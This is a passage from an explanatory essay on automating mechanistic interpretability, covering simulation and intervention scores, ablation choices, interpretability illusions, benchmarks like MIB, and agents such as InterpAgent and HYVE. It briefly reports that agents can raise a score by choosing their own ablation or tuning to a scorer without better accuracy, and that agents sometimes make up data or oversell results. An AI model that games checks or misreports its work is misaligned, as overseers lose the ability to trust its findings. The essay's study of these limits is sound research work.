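- **Coherence:** how well a language model thinks the explanation fits the strongest examples.

The agent revises its explanations where they scored worst and repeats this, usually up to four times. In one case, the original label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, and the revised versions added that the feature responds to informal French. When two different explanations do about equally well, the agent reports both, because a single score would not show that there were two.

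The headline result is less convincing. For each feature, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared one original explanation with four revisions and counted how often a revision ranked first. A revision did so on 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five explanations were equally good and varied independently, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. If the four revisions were nearly identical, the figure would be closer to 50%. Claude's result is 50 features out of 60, only two more than the 48 that would make 80%. In the largest run with GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first on 39.1% of features, more than twice as often as any single revision. A direct comparison between the original and the final revision, on prompts the agent had not seen, would be a much better test.

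The seven metrics are also less independent than they look. Four of them depend on a language model's reading of the explanation, and two are different summaries of the same activations. The agent writes the test prompts for its own explanations, so it can miss cases that would prove it wrong. All seven measure whether an explanation matches the activations, so a feature from a random network could pass them too.

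InterpAgent can also test causes by steering the model along a feature, but this step is optional and does not affect the ranking by default. The published examples are encouraging. When the agent strengthened a feature it had linked to Spanish, the model continued "Hello, my name is" with Carlos and the University of Costa Rica instead of Michael and the University of Iowa. But we can't tell from a handful of examples how often a high-ranking explanation would pass this test.

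The most informative test had known answers. Other researchers had spent about a day finding four neurons that handle quotation marks in a small model trained on Python code. InterpAgent's search found two of them in under two minutes. The prompts were already sorted into categories that included single and double quotes, which helped the search.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. The full procedure cost about $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, 34 times as much as writing a single label, and was estimated to cost under $0.13 with a leading model.

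### What a high score establishes

A high simulation score means that a language model, given the explanation, can predict much of a unit's activity on the test texts. Scores are therefore useful for discarding bad labels, finding features worth studying and comparing averages over many features. A high score is weak evidence that the explanation is right about unusual inputs, or that one feature is easier to explain than another, and it is no evidence that training created the feature or that the model uses it. A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is bad either, as the experts' results suggest.

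The score is therefore more useful for automating labelling than for automating research. Developers can let a pipeline write millions of labels and accept that some will be wrong. An agent that keeps revising an explanation until the score rises may end up with one that is easier for the scorer to apply but no more accurate. To learn whether a model depends on a feature, the agent has to change the feature and observe the effect on the model.

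## Scoring an explanation by intervention

Changing a unit is a stronger test of an explanation than predicting the unit's activations, because two units can behave identically while only one of them affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a toy network in which this happens. It turns an input *x* into three hidden activations and then into an output *y*:

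*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The explanation "*h*₁ stores the input" predicts *h*₁ perfectly, so its simulation score would be 1. But *h*₁ has a weight of zero in the output, and setting it to any other number leaves the output unchanged. Setting *h*₃ to 5 changes the output to 5. Because *h*₁ and *h*₃ are always equal, nobody could tell them apart by watching them, but a single intervention on each is enough.

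### Ablation, faithfulness and causal scrubbing

An ablation overwrites an activation to delete the information it carries. The new value can be zero, the activation's average over many inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another input (resample ablation, a form of activation patching). If the model then fails at a task, its performance on that task depended on the activation.

To test a circuit, a program ablates everything outside it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit *C* as

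*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is a score such as the logit difference, *N* is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the full network, 0.5 with everything ablated and 2.9 with only the circuit intact. Then *f* = 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit comes from a simpler version, which divides the circuit's score by the full network's. Here it would give 2.9/3.5 ≈ 83%.

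A circuit can be faithful even if the description of every head in it is wrong. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents a method that tests the descriptions too. A hypothesis about a network implies that some activations are interchangeable, so a program swaps them and checks whether the behaviour persists.

One hypothesis about the IOI task is that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on only whether the repeated name came first or second. If so, the program can swap in their output from any other sentence with the names in the same order, even if the names differ. If the model starts choosing the wrong name, the heads were also passing on something else that affected its choice. Kissane and colleagues used similar reasoning in their patching test of the position signal.

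The full method makes these swaps separately on every path from input to output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method is often impractical. At each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, a path can go through any of 12 attention heads or skip the layer, which gives 13¹² ≈ 2 × 10¹³ paths through the attention heads alone. The test is also easy to pass with a vague hypothesis. For example, a hypothesis that treats no two activations as equivalent passes because the program has nothing to swap.

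Researchers can also write an explanation as an algorithm and test whether the same change has the same effect in the algorithm and the model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind this approach. Mueller and colleagues give the example of adding 17 and 25 by carrying the one. There is nothing to carry in 30 + 47, so if the algorithm computes 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, it gives 32 instead of 42. The program makes the matching change in the model by copying the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25. If the model also answers 32, the test counts as a match. The share of tests that match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

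| Test | What a person or an agent supplies | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A component | Whether the behaviour changes without it |
| Faithfulness | A circuit | How much of the behaviour the circuit preserves by itself |
| Causal scrubbing | The information that each part carries | Whether supposedly equivalent activations can replace each other |
| Interchange intervention | An algorithm, and the activations that hold its variables | Whether the same change has the same effect in both |

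Nobody has to judge the results by hand, so an agent can run these tests as often as its computing power allows. Someone still has to choose the behaviour, the inputs and the kind of ablation.

### The score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test on the IOI circuit with small, reasonable changes to the method. In the original test, Wang and colleagues had replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages (mean ablation) and treated each position in the sentence separately. Ablating individual connections between components gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when every position was ablated instead of only those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis,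 which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/3 ≈ 83%. Averaging the percentages for each sentence gives (200% + 60%)/2 = 130%. The average can also hide large differences between sentences. On the real circuit, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and there were a few extreme outliers.

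Miller and colleagues offer a partial solution by treating the ablation as part of the task's definition. Zero ablation deletes everything, including the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the components that compute that information. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps what the sentences have in common, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Researchers therefore need to specify which task they mean.

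Miller and colleagues supported this with two tiny models compiled from known programs. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Earlier researchers had used resample ablation to search for circuits but zero ablation to define the right answer, and their search programs seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both, all three search programs they tested recovered the circuits perfectly.

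The reply works well for automation if someone sets the ablation before the search begins. An agent that can choose its own ablation could improve its score without improving its circuit.

### Effects through unused pathways

Patching can also create an effect that does not exist in normal use. In the toy network, *h*₁ varies with the input but cannot affect the output, while *h*₂ can affect the output but is zero on every input. Makelov and colleagues patch along a direction that mixes the two equally. If the network is running on *x* = 1 and the patch comes from a run on *x* = 5, the hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced *h*₃. This happens because the patch uses the difference in *h*₁ between the two runs to switch on *h*₂. A researcher who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that the network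 normally passes its input through *h*₁ and *h*₂.

The team found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. It used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it has the intended effect, to look for a direction that records the order of the names. The search covered the non-attention part of one layer, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the IOI task. Patching along the resulting direction, from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. But patching all of that part of the layer, including this direction, increased the difference by 8%.

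This part of the layer has 3,072 activations but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues removed the portion of their direction that fell in those dimensions and patched again. The effect shrank to 13.5%, although the removed portion has no effect by itself. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check: its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A program can run this check, so an agent could apply it to every direction it finds.

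Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because choosing different axes for the hidden activations would make the illusory direction the genuine one. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss, because intervening on part of the layer had a large effect when intervening on the whole layer did not. Such a direction may still help steer the model, but it is poor evidence of how the model normally does the task.

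### Many explanations can pass

More than one explanation can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

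Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched their steps. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either. The team found 159 ways to match the two algorithms to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and each algorithm had at least one such match.

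The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. The problem may also affect language models. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits made little difference to how well they matched the model.

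Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. Perhaps an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it helps people predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Researchers could also adopt stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. Preferring the simplest circuit is not enough, because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. Findings from a tiny network may also not apply to a large language model, though the team thinks anyone who makes this argument should show why the problem would disappear in the larger model.

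The appeal to usefulness is convincing when the rival explanations agree on everything people care about. Researchers can check all four possible inputs to XOR, but they cannot check every input to a language model, and two explanations with perfect scores on the test sentences may predict different behaviour on other sentences. Explanations may also disagree about where the network represents each variable, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions does not show this.

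### Fitting any algorithm to any network

An interchange intervention needs a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that does the task.

For example, suppose an XOR network has a single hidden number, different for each pair of inputs, and outputs 1 when that number is 2 or 3. The table gives two ways to translate the hidden number.

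| Inputs | Hidden number | Translation into "first input, second input" | Translation into "inputs equal?, first input" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | yes, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | no, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | 1, 0 | no, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 4 | 1, 1 | yes, 1 | 0 |

One researcher claims that the network stores its two inputs separately and then compares them. For the inputs 0 and 1, the network's hidden number is 2. To test the claim, a program translates 2 into "0, 1", changes the first value to 1, and translates "1, 1" back into the hidden number 4. The network then outputs 0, as the claimed algorithm predicts. Another researcher claims that the network first works out whether the inputs are equal and outputs 1 if they are not. This time the program translates 2 into "no, 0", meaning that the inputs are not equal and the first is 0. It changes "no" to "yes" and translates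 "yes, 0" back into the hidden number 1. The network outputs 0, as this algorithm also predicts. Both claims pass every such test, but the hidden number is only a label for the pair of inputs, and the translation performs the steps that each researcher attributes to the network.

The proof extends this idea to large networks. Its main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that, for any output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it. The map can then determine the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would output after the change, and set the activations so that the network produces that output.

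Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with up to 410 million weights, using a simple algorithm for the IOI task with one variable for the order of the names. With a complex enough map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which could not do the task. On the largest model, a complex map scored almost perfectly throughout the model's training, while a linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

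The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But this restriction assumes something about how networks store information, which is part of what interpretability researchers want to discover. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead by linking causally unrelated features to imitate a variable the researcher has proposed. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

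Testing the map on new data is probably a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their complex map for the IOI task had low accuracy on the new names. It had memorised the training names instead of finding a rule the model follows. An automated test can easily include this check, but passing it would not rule out a map that generalises by computing the algorithm itself.

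### Benchmarks and known circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) standardises many of these choices. It covers four tasks, including IOI and arithmetic, and fixes which inputs to patch from. Researchers can refine their methods on public data, but the final score comes from a private test set. For IOI, this set has names and objects that do not appear in the public data, so a map or circuit that depends on particular names should score poorly.

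One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. A program measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, so that a method can't rank first because of one lucky choice of size. It then calculates two scores. The first is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they do better than the full model. The second measures how far faithfulness is from 1 in either direction, so a circuit that outperforms the model scores worse. The second score suits researchers who want to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes.

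Standard scores do not show whether a circuit is the right one, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do the IOI task with a circuit they had specified in advance. Each method ranks the model's connections, and its score is the chance that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside. The best method, a more careful form of attribution patching, scored 0.81. Patching every connection exactly scored 0.28, worse than random rankings (0.44), although it had produced the most faithful circuits on GPT-2 Small. It may have done badly partly because the team ran this slow method on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which can be misleading when several have a joint effect.

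Results from ordinary attribution patching are another reason to be cautious. On GPT-2 Small, circuits found with resample ablation differed from perfect faithfulness by 0.03, compared with 0.29 for circuits found with mean ablation. Miller and colleagues would expect this advantage, because the benchmark also tests circuits with resample ablation. On a different model, whose true circuit is known, mean ablation was slightly better at finding that circuit, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.73. The method that produced more faithful circuits was therefore not the better one at finding the true circuit, though a comparison across two models is rough.

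The other part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find the variables of a given algorithm. Distributed alignment search did best overall, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons. This part uses only examples that the model got right, so a method could score well and still explain the model's errors poorly, as the IOI circuit does.

Testing on known circuits is the most direct way to check whether a high score means a correct explanation. It also gives agents a score to improve, so automation could produce better methods for finding circuits fairly early. The main uncertainty is whether methods that work on planted circuits also work on ordinary models, which may spread a computation over many more components.

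### Rejecting and selecting explanations

The premise that machines can score explanations is more plausible for intervention than for simulation. By intervening, a program can reject the claim that *h*₁ carries the toy network's output, which it could not do by observation alone. An agent can use such tests to discard most of its bad ideas before anyone sees them.

Even a failed test needs interpretation. A program that knocked out the Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit might have concluded that they hardly matter, because backup heads take over when those are removed. In a distributed alignment search for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, even the best layer matched the algorithm in only 65% of tests. The model may add numbers in some other way, or it may store the carry at a token that the search didn't include. The result counts against the combination of algorithm, location and method, and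 an agent has to work out which part is wrong.

Incorrect explanations can also pass the tests. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 explanations, and the correct one passes along with 20 incorrect ones. The tests have removed 979 incorrect explanations without human help, but a random choice from the remaining 21 would have only a 1 in 21 chance of being correct. The agent could then look for an input or an intervention for which the remaining explanations predict different results, and run that experiment. This should work well when the explanations are precise enough for a program to calculate their predictions. If no available experiment distinguishes them, someone has to decide whether their differences matter and how else to choose among them.

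Capabilities researchers rarely have to choose between results that pass the same test. If ten changes all make a model cheaper to run, any of them will do. Interpretability researchers have the same freedom when the goal is a useful tool, as in Pfau's protocol. They have less freedom when people want to know how a model works so that they can trust it in untested situations, because the explanations that passed may imply different behavior in those situations.

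## Splitting interpretability into many small parallel tasks

Researchers can often apply the same procedure to each of a neural network's many parts. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and about 32,000 connections between its components, and autoencoders for larger models have millions of features. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn describes a period when developers could run many thousands of AIs at once, each about as productive as a top human researcher. Interpretability could use all that labour if it divides cleanly into small tasks, but some part-by-part procedures divide much better than others.

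### Labelling features and pruning connections

Labelling features can be split almost perfectly into parallel tasks because no label depends on another. If each label takes a minute, one AI would need about 30 years to label 16 million features, while 10,000 AIs would need 27 hours at the same cost per feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports labelling 540 features for about $50, or nine cents each. Scoring accounted for $45 of the total.

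The search for a circuit looks similar, but its steps depend on each other. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) is the program that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote to automate this search. A person chooses a behaviour, sentences that produce it, altered sentences that don't, and a threshold τ. Starting with the whole network, ACDC works backwards from the output:

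1. It removes one connection, by replacing what the connection carries with its value on an altered sentence.
2. It measures how much further this moves the network's predictions from those of the full model.
3. If the change is smaller than τ, it leaves the connection out permanently. Otherwise, it puts the connection back.
4. It moves on to the next connection and tests it in the network that remains.

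In one of the team's test cases, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the IOI task, a run that treated each attention head as a single unit took eight minutes on one GPU and kept nine heads, all from the published circuit of 26. With a lower threshold, ACDC found more of the published heads, but also many that Wang and colleagues had not documented.

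Labelling is the only one of these two procedures that splits fully into parallel tasks. Researchers can run ACDC on many behaviours at once, but within a run each test depends on which connections the program has already removed. On one task, testing the connections in a different order changed the result.

Testing every connection separately on the full network would avoid this dependence, but it can give the wrong answer. Conmy and colleagues give the example of a component that computes

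output = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y*).

When *x* and *y* are both 1, changing either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, but changing both to 0 makes the output 0. If two AIs each removed a different input, both would report that their input doesn't matter, and combining their reports would give a circuit with neither input, which would fail. ACDC removes the first input, finds that the second is now essential, and keeps it. Its circuit works but omits one of the two inputs the network uses.

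Attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues used in place of ACDC's chain of tests, fails on this example too. A small change to either input has no effect on the output, so both get an estimated effect of zero.

None of these methods explains what the components do, which *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls their major downside. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits, has the same limitation.

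### From features to pairs

Labels describe features one at a time, but a network's behaviour depends on how features interact. A set of *n* features contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 16 million features make about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ pairs. At a minute per pair, the 10,000 AIs that labelled every feature in 27 hours would need about 24,000 years to examine them all. Even at one cent per pair, the work would cost $1.3 trillion. There are about 7 × 10²⁰ groups of three.

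Barez objects to explanations that list concepts separately, because one concept may feed into a second that produces a behaviour only together with a third. He proposes building graphs of how concepts combine. This is a research agenda, and he has not yet reported results.

Researchers can ignore most pairs on any given prompt because nearly all features are inactive. If about 100 features are active on each token, a 20-token prompt has about 2,000 active features and about two million pairs. A computer can easily calculate the connection in each pair, but the result describes only that prompt.

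### Tracing one prompt at a time

Anthropic's attribution graphs take this approach. An attribution graph is a map of how features influence one another, and finally the output, on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. They train a large set of features to reproduce the outputs of a model's non-attention layers, and then substitute the features for those layers. The influence of feature *s* on feature *t* is

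*A* = *a* × *w*,

where *a* is the activation of *s* and *w* is the strength of the connection from *s* to *t* on that prompt. A program calculates these influences and removes the features and connections that contribute least to the output. People then label the remaining features, group related ones, and test the resulting explanation by changing the groups in the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using 30 million features. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".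 Labels alone could have shown that a Texas feature was active, but not that the model used it to find the answer.

The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Even in those cases, Lindsey and colleagues say their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some of the computation is missing because the features do not fully reproduce the layers they replace. The team tested this on a smaller model, using prompts where the original model was right but not very confident. The version with substituted features predicted the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. The team therefore adds correction terms to each graph to make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret these terms.

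The graphs also take attention as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. In one example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" seems to have little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph does not explain. More of the computation is lost when minor features are removed. The default settings keep about a tenth of the features and other nodes, and reduce the behaviour explained by 20%.

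A reduced graph still takes a lot of human work to interpret, because it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. If a person needs three hours per graph, a thousand prompts would take 3,000 hours and, at the team's success rate, yield about 250 satisfying accounts. AIs could share this work by taking one prompt each. Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* (2025) announced free tools that generate these graphs for popular open models, so outside researchers can try interpreting them too.

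Combining the accounts is harder. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude writes rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme in about half of them. The model may not always plan ahead, or their features may not capture every planned word. If 10,000 AIs examined more poems with the same features, they could measure the proportion more precisely, but they could not tell which explanation was right. They would need a better set of features or a different experiment to do that.

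Ameisen and colleagues also tried studying the connections between features without analyzing individual prompts. This helped them understand how a model adds small numbers, but the connections were often harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts.

### When extra AIs stop helping

The number of AIs matters most when the work is large but its parts are independent. Suppose a project takes *W* hours of work in total, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes *L* hours. However well *n* AIs share the work, the project takes at least

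max(*W*/*n*, *L*) hours.

If a project takes 1,000 hours of work and its longest chain of dependent steps takes 100 hours, ten AIs could at best finish in 100 hours, and 1,000 AIs could do no better. To finish sooner, the AIs would have to do the steps in that chain faster or skip some of them.

| Work | What AIs can do at the same time | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling features | Label every feature | Nothing, once the features exist |
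| Running ACDC | Search for circuits for different behaviours | Each test waits for the previous decisions |
| Explaining attribution graphs | Study different prompts | Tests of an explanation wait for the labels and groups |
| A project like the IOI study | Patch all the heads within one round | Each round waits for the results of the previous one |

Some of these delays are deliberate. Lindsey and colleagues choose their labels and groups before they measure the effects of an intervention, so the results cannot influence the choice. An AI that did both steps at once would save time but weaken the test.

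AIs can sometimes shorten a chain of tests by guessing the results in advance. ACDC removes nearly every connection it tests, so 500 AIs could guess that it will remove the next 500 and run those tests at the same time. The first would test the network without one connection, the second without two, and so on. They would keep the results up to the first wrong guess and start again from there. With 68 wrong guesses among 32,000 connections, this would take at most about 130 rounds instead of 32,000 tests in a row, and would find the same circuit.

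Guessing helps much less when the result of a step is hard to predict. In the IOI project, AIs would have wasted their effort if they had started the next steps early on the assumption that knocking out the Name Mover Heads would stop the model from doing the task. Hobbhahn similarly thinks that preparing projects for AIs to carry out is most useful for research that divides into parallel parts, and may be less useful when the work is very sequential.

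### Letting a model divide the work

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggests that an AI could also decide how to divide a project. If AIs can reliably handle tasks of a certain length, an organiser model could split a project of any length into pieces of that size and give each piece to a different AI. The commenter weakly guesses that most tasks would divide into eight-hour pieces. Once AIs could do pieces of the right length, their time horizon would rise sharply for well-specified projects that do not need much computing power.

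Splitting a project into small pieces should work best when a program can check each one. Suppose a project has 20 pieces and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checks, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%. If a program catches every mistake and allows retries, the AI should need only about 22 attempts across all the pieces. Consistent with this argument, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, by the end of 2026, AIs will succeed half the time on software engineering (SWE) tasks that would take people years or decades, provided the tasks are easy to verify and need few new ideas.

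The main objection is that choosing how to split the work may be the hardest part. An organiser has to know which parts interact before it can safely separate them. In the example with *x* and *y*, giving each input to a different AI leads to a wrong conclusion even though both reports are reasonable. The organiser could assign pairs instead. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads make a manageable 10,296 pairs, but its 32,000 connections make about 512 million, and some effects will involve larger groups.

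The commenter asks what a "week long ball of complexity" that AIs could not divide would even look like. The IOI project is a reasonable example. "Find out what the eight backup heads do" would have been a good short task, but nobody could have assigned it before the knockout showed that those heads mattered.

An organiser could instead plan in rounds, assigning some experiments, reading the results and then dividing the remaining work again. The number of rounds would limit the speed, but each round could be much shorter than it is for people. If the IOI project needed 20 rounds and AIs finished each in an hour instead of a week, it would take 20 hours instead of 20 weeks. The organiser would need the judgement to recognise a surprising result and change the plan, and agents often lack that judgement.

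### Explaining components and combining the explanations

Agents have begun to explain circuits piece by piece. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HYVE, an agent that studies one component at a time, much like the agent by Haklay and colleagues. HYVE observes each component's activity, proposes what the component does and tests the proposal by intervening, with up to three attempts per component. It then combines the explanations into a description of the whole circuit.

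The team tested HYVE on 84 circuits in small networks trained to follow known programs, so the team knew what each component did. They gave HYVE each circuit, so it did not have to find them itself. HYVE's accuracy depended on which language model it used. At best, it chose the correct component type from five options 79% of the time and correctly described the overall task 83% of the time.

These scores are only weak evidence that HYVE can combine explanations. The circuits had fewer than two components on average, and the largest had ten. HYVE also saw examples of each network's inputs and outputs, and could sometimes have guessed the task from them. On 31 of the circuits, the team gave the same information to the general-purpose agent Claude Code, without HYVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code described the task correctly just as often as HYVE, although in four cases it never loaded the network.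 HYVE also wrote an account of how information flows between components, but the team did not score it.

A larger test used a ten-component circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. Some components were redundant, which made their roles harder to identify. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HYVE described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. With GPT-5.4, it got six right and three partly right. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been best at describing the overall task in the small networks, it got one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a correlation with the answer as a cause.

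Ten components make only 45 pairs, so even this circuit is a modest test of recombination. Khan and colleagues also mention NeuronScope, a 2026 multi-agent system, but group it with work that explains neurons or features in isolation. In these studies, agents have made more progress explaining separate parts than working out how large numbers of parts interact.

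## Checking the findings of automated researchers

A research project makes many claims that testing its final explanation does not check. An intervention can show whether a circuit preserves a behaviour, but readers also need to know whether the researcher ran the reported experiments, which data they used, and whether the results support the conclusion. Reviewers of human research take much of this on trust. Doing the same with agents would be risky because they could produce far more work and, in Goodfire's experience, sometimes make up data or oversell weak results.

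### Comparing an agent with published research

The simplest check is to give an agent a question that people have already answered and compare the answers. Haklay and colleagues did this with six published circuit analyses, using their research agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1. Two of the analyses covered the IOI task, in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The others covered choosing a later year, completing acronyms, recalling the colour of an object, and tracking which object is in which box. Each circuit had between 8 and 64 components.

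The agent studied the components using attention patterns, the logit lens and activation patching. It made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. Claude then grouped components that seemed to share a function. To score the work, GPT-5 matched each explanation to the published description that fitted it best. A program counted how often GPT-5 chose the right description and compared the agent's groups with the published ones.

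The agent's accounts came close to the human ones but usually didn't fully match them. A much simpler system did about as well. In that system, a program ran the same tools on ten sentences, with randomly chosen sentences for the patching, and Claude explained each component in a single pass, with no chance to run follow-up experiments. On this measure, letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently help.

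Perhaps the agent learned little from the extra experiments, or perhaps the score doesn't measure what it learned. Haklay and colleagues point out that the score doesn't cover the research process, and they consider the agent's ability to refine its hypotheses a key advantage. But that process can also go wrong, as it did when the agent studied one of the Name Mover Heads. The agent reported that the head identifies human recipients, and only in social situations. Wang and colleagues had found that this head copies names in general, while earlier heads steer it away from the repeated name. The agent also concluded that the head carries positional information rather than a name's identity, although in its own results the head strongly promoted a particular name. Despite these errors, GPT-5 would probably match the agent's account to the Name Movers, because it had only six descriptions to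 choose from.

A better test might check whether each explanation predicts what a component does on new sentences. An agent that had tried unusual sentences would then have a fair chance to benefit from them.

### When the published answer is wrong or already known

Comparing an agent's findings with published work also assumes that the published work is right. An earlier study of Pythia-160M had labelled one head a "previous-token" head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may still be partly right, since many heads have several roles, but an agent that rejected it would lose marks for a reasonable conclusion. In the task with boxes, the original researchers had described 40 heads as a group that fetches the right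 object. When Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples, some did not behave as that description implies.

Some published answers are also easy to guess. In the task about years, the original study sorted components into two groups, one containing only attention heads and the other only non-attention layers. Anyone who knows a component's type can put it in the right group without running an experiment.

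The agent's training data may also have contained the answer. When the team asked Claude about the IOI circuit, without experiments or web access, it listed many of the heads by layer and number and described what they do. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit. Yet Claude never reported recognising the task during the study, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms. Neither system reproduced the published findings perfectly, even though the model behind both had effectively memorised them. Unfamiliar wording and a few mistakes are therefore poor evidence that an agent worked something out for itself.

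Claude did not recognise the published study of the task with boxes but still guessed an algorithm much like the one in the paper. Researchers have closely studied only a few circuits, mostly for simple behaviours, so a well-informed guess has a good chance of being right.

To find out how far Claude relied on memory, the team corrupted the experimental results for the IOI task before showing them to it:

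corrupted result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

With α = 0, Claude sees the real data, and with α = 1 it sees only shuffled data. Both systems became much less accurate when α rose above 0.7. The corruption would make little difference if Claude were reciting the paper, so memory alone cannot explain their scores. At lower values of α they lost very little accuracy. Claude may have recognised the real pattern through the noise, or it may have filled the gaps from memory.

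### Swapping heads that should do the same job

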